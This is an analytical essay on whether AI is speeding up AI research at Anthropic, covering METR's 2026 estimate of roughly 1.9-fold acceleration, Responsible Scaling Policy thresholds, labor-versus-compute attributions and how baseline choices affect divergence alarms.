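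There is little evidence about how much compute Mythos Preview used. Greenblatt guessed about 10²⁷ FLOP, based on Anthropic's total compute supply. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that this roughly matches Epoch AI's compute trend. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year from GPT-4 would give 1.4 to 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP by April 2026, so Mythos Preview may have been somewhat below the industry trend. But the capability line includes only Anthropic's models, so what matters is whether Mythos Preview used an unusually large amount of compute for an Anthropic model. The analysis found no reliable compute figures for the company's recent models.

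Size and human research could both be part of the answer. Greenblatt expected much of the new generation of models' improvement to come from larger or better initial training, and Anthropic's undisclosed advances might have made a larger model worthwhile. Todd considered four explanations: a fluke, an unusually large increase in compute, general skills that let AI agents handle ever longer tasks, and AI assistance with research. He found the first two most plausible but could not rule out the others.

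These explanations call for different baselines. If Anthropic made a one-time move to a larger model, later models should improve at the old rate from a higher starting point. An analyst who adopted 28.8 points a year as the new trend would find a shortfall of 15 points after twelve months, more than a year of progress at the old rate, even though progress had not slowed. Anthropic concluded in June that the shift was a one-time change, because Claude Mythos 5 was about as far above the old line as Mythos Preview had been. But in July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was also above the line, which no earlier Opus model had been. Either Opus models had also grown larger, or something other than size had improved them.

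## METR's 2026 measurement of Anthropic's acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy now depends on a baseline. The version that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and if the automation of research is a plausible cause.

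This is a divergence alarm with a limit of 2 on the slope ratio. Its baseline is the fastest earlier pace, which is harder to double than the average pace, so false alarms should be rarer. But every estimated slope contains some error, so the highest of several estimates will tend to be too high.

The AECI slopes that Anthropic published in spring 2026 show how much the choice matters. The table applies the July threshold's limit of 2 to the slope after Claude Opus 4.5, which was 28.8 points a year, although the threshold did not exist when the slopes were published.

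| Baseline, points a year | Limit at twice the baseline | 28.8 divided by the baseline | Crosses the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6, one line through eight models | 27.2 | 2.1 | Yes |
| 15.5, before Opus 4.5 | 31.0 | 1.9 | No |
| 15.7, before Opus 4.6 | 31.4 | 1.8 | No |

If the rule uses the fastest rate, the limit is 15.7 points a year and the alarm isn't triggered. But the highest and lowest limits differ by only 4.2 points a year, or 1.6 points over the four and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. That difference is smaller than Anthropic's error interval for Mythos Preview's score, which was 6.6 points wide.

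### Anthropic's August report and METR's review

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic stated in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The company also stated that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems.

Anthropic was less definite in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was slightly below 2 and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

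METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon tests, read the private version and calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That criticism seems fair, because with a baseline of 15.5 AECI points a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 would be about half a point a year, which is too small to measure.

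METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had on July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two organizations therefore disagreed less about the pace than about how to report an estimate near a threshold.

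METR (2026) had been more critical in May. It agreed with Anthropic's February Risk Report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but judged the evidence inadequate. This was partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked a large speedup from AI that can't yet do the research alone, a case the July threshold covers.

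The August statement and the July threshold both refer to a factor of 2, but they use different baselines. In August, Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been at the same time without AI, while the threshold compares it with an earlier pace. Suppose research now moves at 1.9 times its old rate. If research would have slowed to 0.9 times the old rate without AI, because the easier ideas were used up, AI has made it 2.1 times as fast. If hiring would have raised it to 1.1 times the old rate without AI, AI has made it only 1.7 times as fast.

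### METR's access and Anthropic's redactions

METR published its own measurement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on November 5, 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

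METR had unusually broad access for an outside group, but it could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It therefore contributed an independent analysis of scores that came largely from Anthropic.

Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The findings did depend on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The AECI is the main evidence readers can still examine, but METR based its overall judgment on more than that.

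The redacted evidence may not be decisive either. METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were uncertain about it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR to imply that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but outsiders cannot tell how much stronger it is.

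### The estimate of 1.9

METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's AECI scores have since grown 1.9 times as fast as they did during the baseline, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

More broadly, METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff involved held this view.

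The central estimate of 1.9 is 5% below the policy's limit of 2, and the interval extends well above and below that limit. If errors above 1.9 are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the upper end of the interval implies about a 40% chance that the true ratio exceeds 2. That calculation assumes METR's model and data are correct, so it is not the probability that Anthropic has crossed its threshold.

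*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year. Dividing this by the estimated ratio of 1.9 gives an earlier baseline slope of about 15.3 points a year, close to the steeper baselines from the spring. With the 13.6-point baseline, the ratio would be 2.1, which would cross the limit. The comparison is approximate because Anthropic recalculates the index as it adds models and tests, so the scale may have shifted since April.

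Accounts of the assessment also differ on the baseline period. Cotra describes a comparison with the previous twelve months, and Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, compare the pace with a year earlier. The difference doesn't matter if Anthropic improved steadily throughout METR's 19-month baseline. But if it improved by 12 points a year for the first seven months and 17 points a year for the next twelve, the average would be 15.2 points a year. A recent slope of 29 would then be 1.9 times the 19-month baseline but only 1.7 times the twelve-month one.

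Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The public slope ratio is 1.9, which is less than a doubling, so it doesn't settle the question alone. Cotra relies on METR's overall judgment of about a doubling, and the policy also covers a doubling that Anthropic only expects.

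### Choices that change the ratio

METR's estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, which would mean the pace has nearly tripled. Several choices about how to analyze the data visibly affect the estimate.

Including unreleased models raises the estimate. Mowshowitz puts the change at about 1.7 to 1.9, comparing METR's figure with an earlier one from an Anthropic system card. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule out the possibility that Mythos Preview was a one-time step with the same rate of progress before and after it, because they continue to improve faster than the old trend. The public models alone would leave that possibility open.

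dprkay noticed that two of those internal models share dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. Each pair may be two versions of the same underlying model. If so, treating them as separate observations will make the error band too narrow.

A model that Anthropic has never released has no launch date, so an analyst must choose one. Moving the end of a 13-month series one month earlier would raise the slope by 8%. Against a baseline of 15.3 points per year, a 29-point rise is 1.75 times as fast if it took 13 months and 1.9 times as fast if it took 12.

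The estimated acceleration also depends on whether the fitted line can jump. When dprkay refitted METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. In another fit, the slope changed ten weeks after Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for the model to affect research, and the ratio was 1.69.

These fits describe the same scores and differ mainly in how they divide the rise. Suppose that 4 of the 29 points gained in a year came from a single move to a larger model. The remaining 25 are 1.6 times what the old slope predicts. This lower ratio is better for forecasting next year's models, because the move to a larger model won't automatically happen again. But an analyst who removes those 4 points is assuming that AI-assisted research did not contribute to them.

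The acceleration remains when the Mythos models are left out. dprkay's recent line for the remaining models, mainly Opus, rises 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 for Mythos. The two lines would soon cross if they continued, so at least one slope must change. dprkay suggests that Opus is catching up partly because Anthropic can train it on Mythos outputs.

| Analysis | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
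| METR, Anthropic's models including internal ones | 1.9 |
| Earlier estimate cited by Mowshowitz, before the newest internal models | About 1.7 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos and a change of slope | 1.63 |
| dprkay, jump and a change of slope ten weeks later | 1.69 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |

Every row except the last would trigger an alarm set at 1.5, but none would trigger one set at 2. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached 2. If so, a single line fitted to the whole year would understate the current pace.

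### Anthropic's past or the industry's

The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

An understated score near the breakpoint would substantially inflate the measured acceleration, because it makes the earlier slope too shallow and the later one too steep. In a simplified case, Anthropic's trend rises at 15.3 points a year for 19 months, then by 29 points over the next 12. If the score where the two lines meet should have been 4 points higher, the slopes become 17.8 and 25 points a year, and their ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.4. A 4-point error in one score would not be surprising, but to have this effect, the scores of Anthropic's late-2025 models would have to be too low in general.

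Differences in benchmark tuning would instead make 1.4 too low. If other developers increasingly trained their models for the tests, their scores rose faster than their abilities, and the industry's earlier slope is too steep. Even a constant advantage from tuning could matter if the fit follows the leading models, because a switch to a leader that tunes its models less would hide some of the recent progress.

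The public ECI gives a rough check. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, the record score rose 19 points a year, or 1.4 times Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year for reasoning models. That rate comes from only two scores, and Epoch AI changed its method between them. If the change stretched the scale by as much as GPT-6 Astra's revised score suggests, the ratio is only about 1.15.

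Anthropic's own past is the natural baseline for judging whether its research has sped up. The industry trend is a better baseline for judging whether AI as a whole is advancing faster than before, because a company that is only catching up departs from its own past trend without departing from the industry trend.

### Whether Anthropic's break was a delayed copy of OpenAI's

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, responded to METR's assessment by proposing that this is what happened. Looking at each developer separately, nostalgebraist attributes the industry's change of slope in 2024 to OpenAI, which sped up, overtook the others and for a while set most of the records. Anthropic's trend shows no such change in 2024.

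Anthropic's trend steepened in late 2025. According to nostalgebraist, the public ECI also shows this, even without internal models, and the pattern resembles OpenAI's, in which the slope suddenly doubled and progress was roughly linear before and after. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before each company's slope doubled, so it was also faster afterwards and took the lead.

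Each company has sped up once, by about the same factor. If AI assistance had doubled the pace on top of the gain from reasoning models, the frontier would now be moving about four times as fast as it did before 2024, which it is not. Few people credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, when agents were much weaker. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may have the same cause as OpenAI's, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving a year later.

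This also suggests another explanation for the all-developer ratio of 1.4. METR's baseline period begins in March 2024, so the industry's baseline includes about a year of OpenAI's faster progress, while Anthropic's includes only the slow period. That would make the all-developer ratio lower than Anthropic's even if every score were accurate.

Timing is one difficulty for nostalgebraist's account. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before METR's breakpoint. The account therefore requires the speedup to have come when Anthropic began to use reinforcement learning on a much larger scale, not when it first trained a model to reason. That is possible, but confirming it would require internal compute figures.

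METR's position is compatible with part of the objection. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI only for the current period, and thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Staff estimates of productivity also suggest that AI could account for today's pace but probably not for the original break. The gain that Anthropic's researchers reported from Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, would speed up progress by at most 1.3 times, as noted earlier. According to Cotra, staff now report about a 12-fold gain. That implies a speedup of 1.6 times under Anthropic's estimate of how progress responds to productivity, and 2.7 times under Greenblatt's.

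Such surveys are weak evidence, as METR itself argued in its May review. The sequence also requires a coincidence, because if AI's contribution grew through 2026 while the slope stayed the same, something else must have been declining at about the same rate. In Cotra's model, that could be the supply of easier ideas, which faster research uses up sooner, so that keeping the same pace takes ever more labor. No coincidence is needed if the slope rose during 2026, as dprkay reads it. A single delayed speedup from reinforcement learning explains a straight line more simply, though the error bars are wide enough that the trend could be curved.

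The Anthropic staff who were interviewed didn't agree on one cause either. Of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's assessment, dprkay counts two who mentioned hiring, one of whom called it the biggest factor. Another favored an explanation that Anthropic redacted, which is described only as unrelated to AI.

The dispute also affects the threshold. If Anthropic reached 29 points a year before AI contributed much, and kept up that pace long enough to count as sustained, then 29 becomes the baseline and the threshold rises from about 31 points a year to 58. An analyst who accepts nostalgebraist's explanation but keeps the pre-break baseline would be counting the gain from reinforcement learning towards a threshold meant to detect automated research.

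### Data that could separate the two explanations

One useful measure is the loss after pretraining, the initial training on text. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining loss over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on December 4, 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published OpenAI's a month earlier. Kaplan (2026) notes that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

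If reinforcement learning alone caused the break, Anthropic's AECI should have steepened in late 2025 while its loss stayed on its old trend. If AI is speeding up research in general, the loss should eventually fall faster too, by more than growth in pretraining compute can explain. dprkay expects the speedup to take longer to appear in loss than in reinforcement learning, perhaps three to six months. Because loss falls over time at both companies, the test is whether and when Anthropic's starts to fall faster.

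The bend would be small. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example had a loss 0.06 above the floor under the 2024 refit. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, then with the exponent of 0.178, a year of normal progress would reduce that gap to 0.040. At double the pace, effective compute would grow 100-fold and the gap would shrink to 0.026. The difference is about 0.014, which Anthropic could measure on a fixed set of text but an outsider could easily miss on a chart.

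An unchanged loss trend would not rule out AI assistance, because AI might help mainly with reinforcement learning, where much of the work is writing software and creating tasks that computers can check. Monthly figures for the compute Anthropic used on reinforcement learning would help, because a sharp increase shortly before October 2025, similar to OpenAI's in 2024, would support nostalgebraist's view. According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes from METR's assessment, METR had access to training compute broken down by type, but the public doesn't have these figures.

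OpenAI's trend offers a separate test because its researchers also use AI agents. A second bend in that trend in 2026 would be hard to attribute to the late arrival of reasoning models. The public evidence is ambiguous so far because GPT-6 Astra rose clearly above Epoch AI's trend line only after the November change in method.

The explanations also lead to different forecasts. dprkay suspects that reinforcement learning already takes such a large share of training compute that the share can't double again. If the expansion of reinforcement learning caused Anthropic's acceleration, growth should slow as its share levels off, unless total compute grows faster. If AI assistance is now the main cause, each stronger model should help sustain or increase the pace.

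## How much of Anthropic's acceleration compute growth explains

METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. More chips or staff could also have raised the pace, so AI's contribution to the speedup is a residual, what remains after an analyst subtracts the effect of the other inputs. Its size depends on which inputs the analyst counts and how much growth in each they treat as normal.

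### Training compute and research compute

Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, describe the final training run as only the last step in developing a model. Developers first run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. Compute for the final run raises a model's capability directly. The rest, research compute, helps researchers find methods that make later training runs more efficient.

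METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny. If training compute grew at its usual rate, the old trend already includes its effect. But research compute could have grown faster than before while training compute stayed on trend.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is exactly twice as fast as before, AI contributes 0.8 of the added 1.0, and progress without it would be 1.2 times as fast as before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

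Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. The material METR saw but couldn't describe included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety before METR reached a conclusion. That check might have given METR firmer figures on where the compute went, though it would not necessarily have separated experiments from final training runs.

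### A formula for the speed of research

Much of the public argument uses a formula that Ryan Greenblatt set out in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

$$\text{research speed}\propto L^{0.55}\times C^{0.45}$$

L is labor, measured by how fast the staff effectively work with AI's help, and C is research compute. The exponents add up to 1 because research should go twice as fast if everyone works twice as fast and has twice the compute for experiments, but less than twice as fast if only one of these doubles.

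Suppose that labor becomes 4 times as productive and research compute triples. Labor multiplies the speed of research by 4^0.55 = 2.14 and compute multiplies it by 3^0.45 = 1.64, so research goes 3.5 times as fast. The natural logarithms of the two factors, 0.76 for labor and 0.49 for compute, add up to the logarithm of the total speedup, so on this scale labor accounts for about 61% of it.

Without logarithms, labor's share would depend on whether the analyst added labor or compute first. Adding labor first raises the speed from 1 to 2.14, which is 45% of the total increase. If compute is added first, labor then raises the speed from 1.64 to 3.51, which is 75% of the total.

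Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and thinks it somewhat plausible that they are 0.7 for labor and 0.3 for compute, or the reverse. The choice changes labor's share far more than it changes the total.

| Labor exponent | Research speed with 4× labor and 3× compute | Labor's share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 35% |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 61% |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 75% |

Some of the labor gain may also come from hiring. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff grew 1.6-fold a year. If hiring supplied a factor of 1.6 in the example and AI the remaining 2.5, the shares would be 21% for hiring, 40% for AI and 39% for compute. This probably overstates hiring's share, because Greenblatt argues that adding people helps much less than making existing staff faster.

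These shares come from comparing this year's inputs with last year's. But as Cotra explains, the old pace of progress already depended on growth in staff and compute, because better methods get harder to find. If staff had always grown 1.6-fold a year and research compute 3-fold, the same growth this year would only keep the pace steady. AI's factor of 2.5 would be the only new element, so it would make research 1.7 times as fast as before and account for the whole acceleration.

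AI's share is therefore 40% if the baseline is last year's inputs and 100% if the baseline is the usual growth in those inputs. The second baseline suits a claim about acceleration, and it counts research compute as a contributor only to the extent that compute is growing faster than it used to.

### The labor speedup behind a doubling

Faster research speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because part of that progress comes from larger training runs. Greenblatt attributes roughly two thirds of progress to better methods and one third to training compute. If labor is 4 times as productive, research goes 2.14 times as fast, and overall progress goes 2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast. Doubling overall progress would require research to go 2.5 times as fast, which would require labor to be 5.3 times as productive.

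Cotra starts from METR's finding that the overall pace of progress doubled and works back to the labor gain needed to explain it. If training compute stays on trend, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's part in it. Treating labor and research compute as equally important gives each an exponent of 0.5, so the labor gain must be the square of the speedup in methods, or 4 to 9 times. Greenblatt's labor exponent of 0.55 would give 3.5 to 7.4 times.

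That range applies at the start of an acceleration. Cotra suggests that the gain today is about 10-fold, with a lot of uncertainty, because the faster research has used up some of the easier ideas. This is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal Slack polls, but METR gave those polls little weight because people answered without much deliberation.

More careful estimates are lower, though they also concern earlier models. Thomas Kwa (2026), of METR, began with Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, their total output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This could fall to about 2 if the code is wordier and AI helps less with the most important code. Kwa's central estimate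 is about 2.5.

The table uses Greenblatt's formula to convert several labor estimates into overall progress. It assumes that compute and hiring grow at their usual rates, and it ignores that easy ideas would run out faster.

| Estimate of the labor gain | Labor gain | Research speed | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's own guess for Mythos Preview | 1.55 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Kwa's central estimate from code output | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
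| Anthropic's spring survey | 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Needed for a doubling | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| October Slack polls | 12 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives more direct evidence on how quickly the gain is growing. In its experiment, participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

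Anthropic's researchers had reported a median twofold gain from Opus 4.6. If the experiment's result applied to all their work, Fable 5 would raise the gain to 3.6-fold, which implies that overall progress would be about 1.7 times as fast. That is probably too high, because the pilot tested one engineering task with a clear measure of success. Greenblatt also guessed that Mythos Preview helped more with research engineering than with researchers' work as a whole.

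### Tadepalli's argument about research compute

The calculations that work backward from a doubling to labor assume that research compute stayed on its usual path. Karthik Tadepalli disputes this in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). If AI lets researchers produce more ideas and code them faster, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give researchers proportionally more compute to test those ideas. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

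Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the November 28 post, divides the acceleration between AI and compute. If AI doubles labor and Anthropic also doubles research compute, research goes 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2 times as fast, with 55% of the speedup attributed to AI and 45% to compute. Applying that split to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI and 36% for compute, with 20% unexplained.

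Tadepalli infers the increase in research compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it. Some staff interviews fit the argument. According to Barlark, one researcher told METR that ideas and compute still limited their work but code no longer did.

Labor and compute increase equally only if research compute has a constant marginal cost, meaning each extra unit costs the same as the last. It probably doesn't, because Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and customers. The next table shows the case where AI makes labor 4 times as productive and Anthropic adds research compute until another unit is no longer worth its cost.

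| Rise in marginal cost when research compute doubles | Best increase in research compute | AI's share of the joint gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0× | 55% |
| 1.5× | 2.0× | 72% |
| 2× | 1.6× | 78% |
| 2.5× | 1.5× | 81% |

AI's share of the joint gain reaches 80% only if marginal cost rises almost 2.5-fold with every doubling, which Tadepalli considers unlikely. The formula also assumes labor can partly replace compute. If researchers can't make much use of extra labor without extra compute, as the interviews suggest, AI's share stays below 75% even when marginal cost rises 4-fold with each doubling.

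Anthropic might also have been slow to move compute to research. At a constant marginal cost, AI's share could be 80% only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. Tadepalli doubts this too, because leading developers think constantly about how to allocate compute.

The exponents are a weaker point. Tadepalli argues that the main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact equation. But if METR's 80% is split between AI and compute, AI's share is below half only when labor's exponent is below 0.625. With Greenblatt's higher value of 0.7, AI's share would be 56%.

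Tadepalli argues against a high labor exponent because AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute. If companies spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, labor's exponent should be below 0.55. The estimate that Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI is higher, at about 0.67, which would put AI's share at 54%. The question can't yet be settled from Anthropic's spending, because Epoch AI couldn't separate the company's staff costs from its other expenses.

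### Whether Anthropic had enough compute

Public spending figures put an upper bound on how far research compute could have risen above its usual trend. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. The bill for all of 2023 was $433 million. These totals don't show how much went to research.

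Suppose overall progress has doubled, and AI and extra research compute together account for 80% of the increase. Research must then run about 2.2 times as fast as before. In Tadepalli's simplest case, labor and research compute are each 2.2 times what their usual trend would give. If Anthropic's total compute stayed on trend, research's share of it must have grown 2.2 times as large, which is impossible if the share started above 45%. But growth in total compute may have exceeded its average over the past year, so this constraint limits the argument but doesn't refute it.

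The dispute also affects the estimate of how much AI is helping researchers. To explain the same acceleration, labor would have to be 2.2 times as productive if research compute rose 2.2-fold above its usual path, but 4.2 times as productive if compute stayed on that path.

METR's 80% could be right even if Tadepalli is right about the compute. Anthropic may have bought the extra compute only because AI had made it useful, and Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the effect of that compute as well. This is a reasonable way to assign causes, since neither labor nor compute would have increased this way without AI, but it doesn't show what would happen if chips ran short. If labor rose 2.2-fold and research compute stayed on its usual path, research would go only 1.5 times as fast and overall progress 1.4 times as fast, compared with 1.8 times with the extra compute. Tadepalli's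 account therefore supports the case for regulations that limit research compute.

The distinction also affects thresholds based only on AI's own contribution. Kwa describes a case in which research compute grows 8-fold over two years while labor becomes 3.5 times as productive. Under the formula, research becomes 5.1 times as fast, but AI directly contributes only a factor of 2. Some of the remaining speedup would normally offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so the pace of discovery would rise by less than a factor of 5.1. Research could still speed up a great deal before AI's contribution reached such a threshold.

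### A time-horizon baseline that depends on compute

A trend fitted only to dates assumes that compute will keep growing as before. Whitfill and colleagues make compute growth an explicit part of the baseline for METR's time horizon. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that better methods come from experiments but get harder to find as methods improve. In the long run, if training and research compute grow at the same rate, this gives

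$$g_H=\gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g_C$$

Here g_H and g_C are the growth rates of the time horizon and compute on a logarithmic scale. γ, about 0.45, measures how much the time horizon responds to effective compute. The ratio λ/β, about 0.95, measures how much growth in research compute speeds up the improvement of methods. If both values stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the time horizon's growth rate. For example, if compute growth slowed from quadrupling to doubling each year, a time horizon that had doubled every 7 months would double every 14.

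An analyst using the old trend would expect the time horizon to grow 3.3-fold in the first year after the slowdown, but it would grow only 1.8-fold. An alarm set at half the expected value would go off after 14 months. The baseline that includes compute would show no residual, because models would still be improving as fast as expected from their compute growth. When Whitfill and colleagues included human labor and left its growth unchanged, halving compute growth cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. Including labor therefore changes the prediction little.

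Under OpenAI's own compute forecast, in which growth slows around 2028, the model projects that AI systems would complete month-long tasks with 50% probability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% probability, the delay is 7 years instead of 4, because the 80% horizon starts out shorter and more of its growth would occur during the slowdown.

Such a slowdown is plausible. Epoch AI notes that leading developers have been taking a growing share of the world's AI compute. Once they hold most of it, their compute can grow only about as fast as chip production.

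The experimental support for the model is limited. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where models share a recipe but differ in compute, a common slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizons. Adjusting for how efficiently each model divided its compute between parameters and data raised this to 95%. However, Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of those time horizons from other benchmarks, and results from these two families don't establish whether the slope will hold for much larger models.

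The model's main assumption is that compute, not labor, limits research. If so, a lasting doubling of Anthropic's pace would require compute growth to double on a logarithmic scale, from 4-fold to 16-fold a year. Anthropic's spending grows about 4-fold a year on average, so the model would leave much of the measured acceleration unexplained. Possible explanations include AI labor and the reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist proposes.

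Greenblatt's formula needs a much smaller increase because it describes the pace at one moment. A one-time increase in labor or research compute speeds up discovery, but if both inputs then return to their usual growth, the pace eventually returns to the old trend because better ideas become harder to find. Slower compute growth would help separate AI's contribution from that of compute. If compute growth halved but time horizons kept doubling every 7 months, AI labor would be a much stronger explanation than it is while compute is growing quickly.

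### Figures that would settle the shares

The most useful missing data is Anthropic's monthly research compute since March 2024, excluding final training runs and customer use. It would show whether research compute grew faster after October 2025, as Tadepalli's argument requires. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how developers allocate compute and how much of their research is done by AI, and it gives a snapshot for Anthropic. The company would also have to publish past figures, because a snapshot can't show a change in growth.

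*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives a more detailed proposal, in which companies would log the chip hours of every workload and publish totals for different uses. In its example of a company that isn't slowing down, capabilities research takes 66% of compute. If Anthropic's share were that high now and its total compute had stayed on trend, a 2.2-fold increase would mean the share had risen from about 30%. Companies would still need to report experiments separately from final training runs.

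Compute records alone can't determine the exponents. Anthropic could estimate them from cases where a team received more compute without more staff, or better AI tools without more compute. The company would also have to publish the algorithmic progress estimates it redacted and its research headcount, which analysts would need to subtract the effect of hiring. Randomized tests like METR's, repeated on open-ended research tasks with the models Anthropic uses internally, would measure the labor gain better than staff surveys.

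## Fixed, updated and revised baselines

METR judged Anthropic's recent pace against a fixed period, March 2024 to October 2025. As new models arrive, an analyst can leave such a baseline unchanged, refit it to include them, or revise past judgments using better data. A fixed baseline and a constantly refitted one fail in opposite ways. Revising past judgments avoids some of those failures, but it gets harder as old models become unavailable.

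### How refitting hides a gradual speedup

Suppose AI progress speeds up by 20% every year, and an alarm goes off when the pace is at least 30% above the baseline. An analyst who uses the previous year as the baseline finds a 20% rise every time, so the alarm never goes off, even though the pace doubles in four years.

| Years elapsed | Pace | Divided by last year's pace | Divided by the average of all earlier years | Divided by the starting pace |
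|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.20 | 1.31 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.20 | 1.42 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 1.20 | 1.55 | 2.07 |

Averaging all the earlier years is a compromise. It barely triggers the alarm in year 2, and by year 4 it shows a speedup of 55%. The actual speedup is 107%, which only the fixed baseline shows in full.

A fixed baseline keeps raising alarms after a change in trend is already known. Suppose the baseline starts at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130 in June 2024 and rises 8 points a year, the slope from before the 2024 acceleration, with an alarm limit of 4 points. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, all 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, exceed the baseline by more than that limit, and the residual grows from about 5 points to 17. After the first few alarms, the analyst knows that the trend has changed,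 and the rest add little. They could also hide a second acceleration, because the alarm would already be on when it began.

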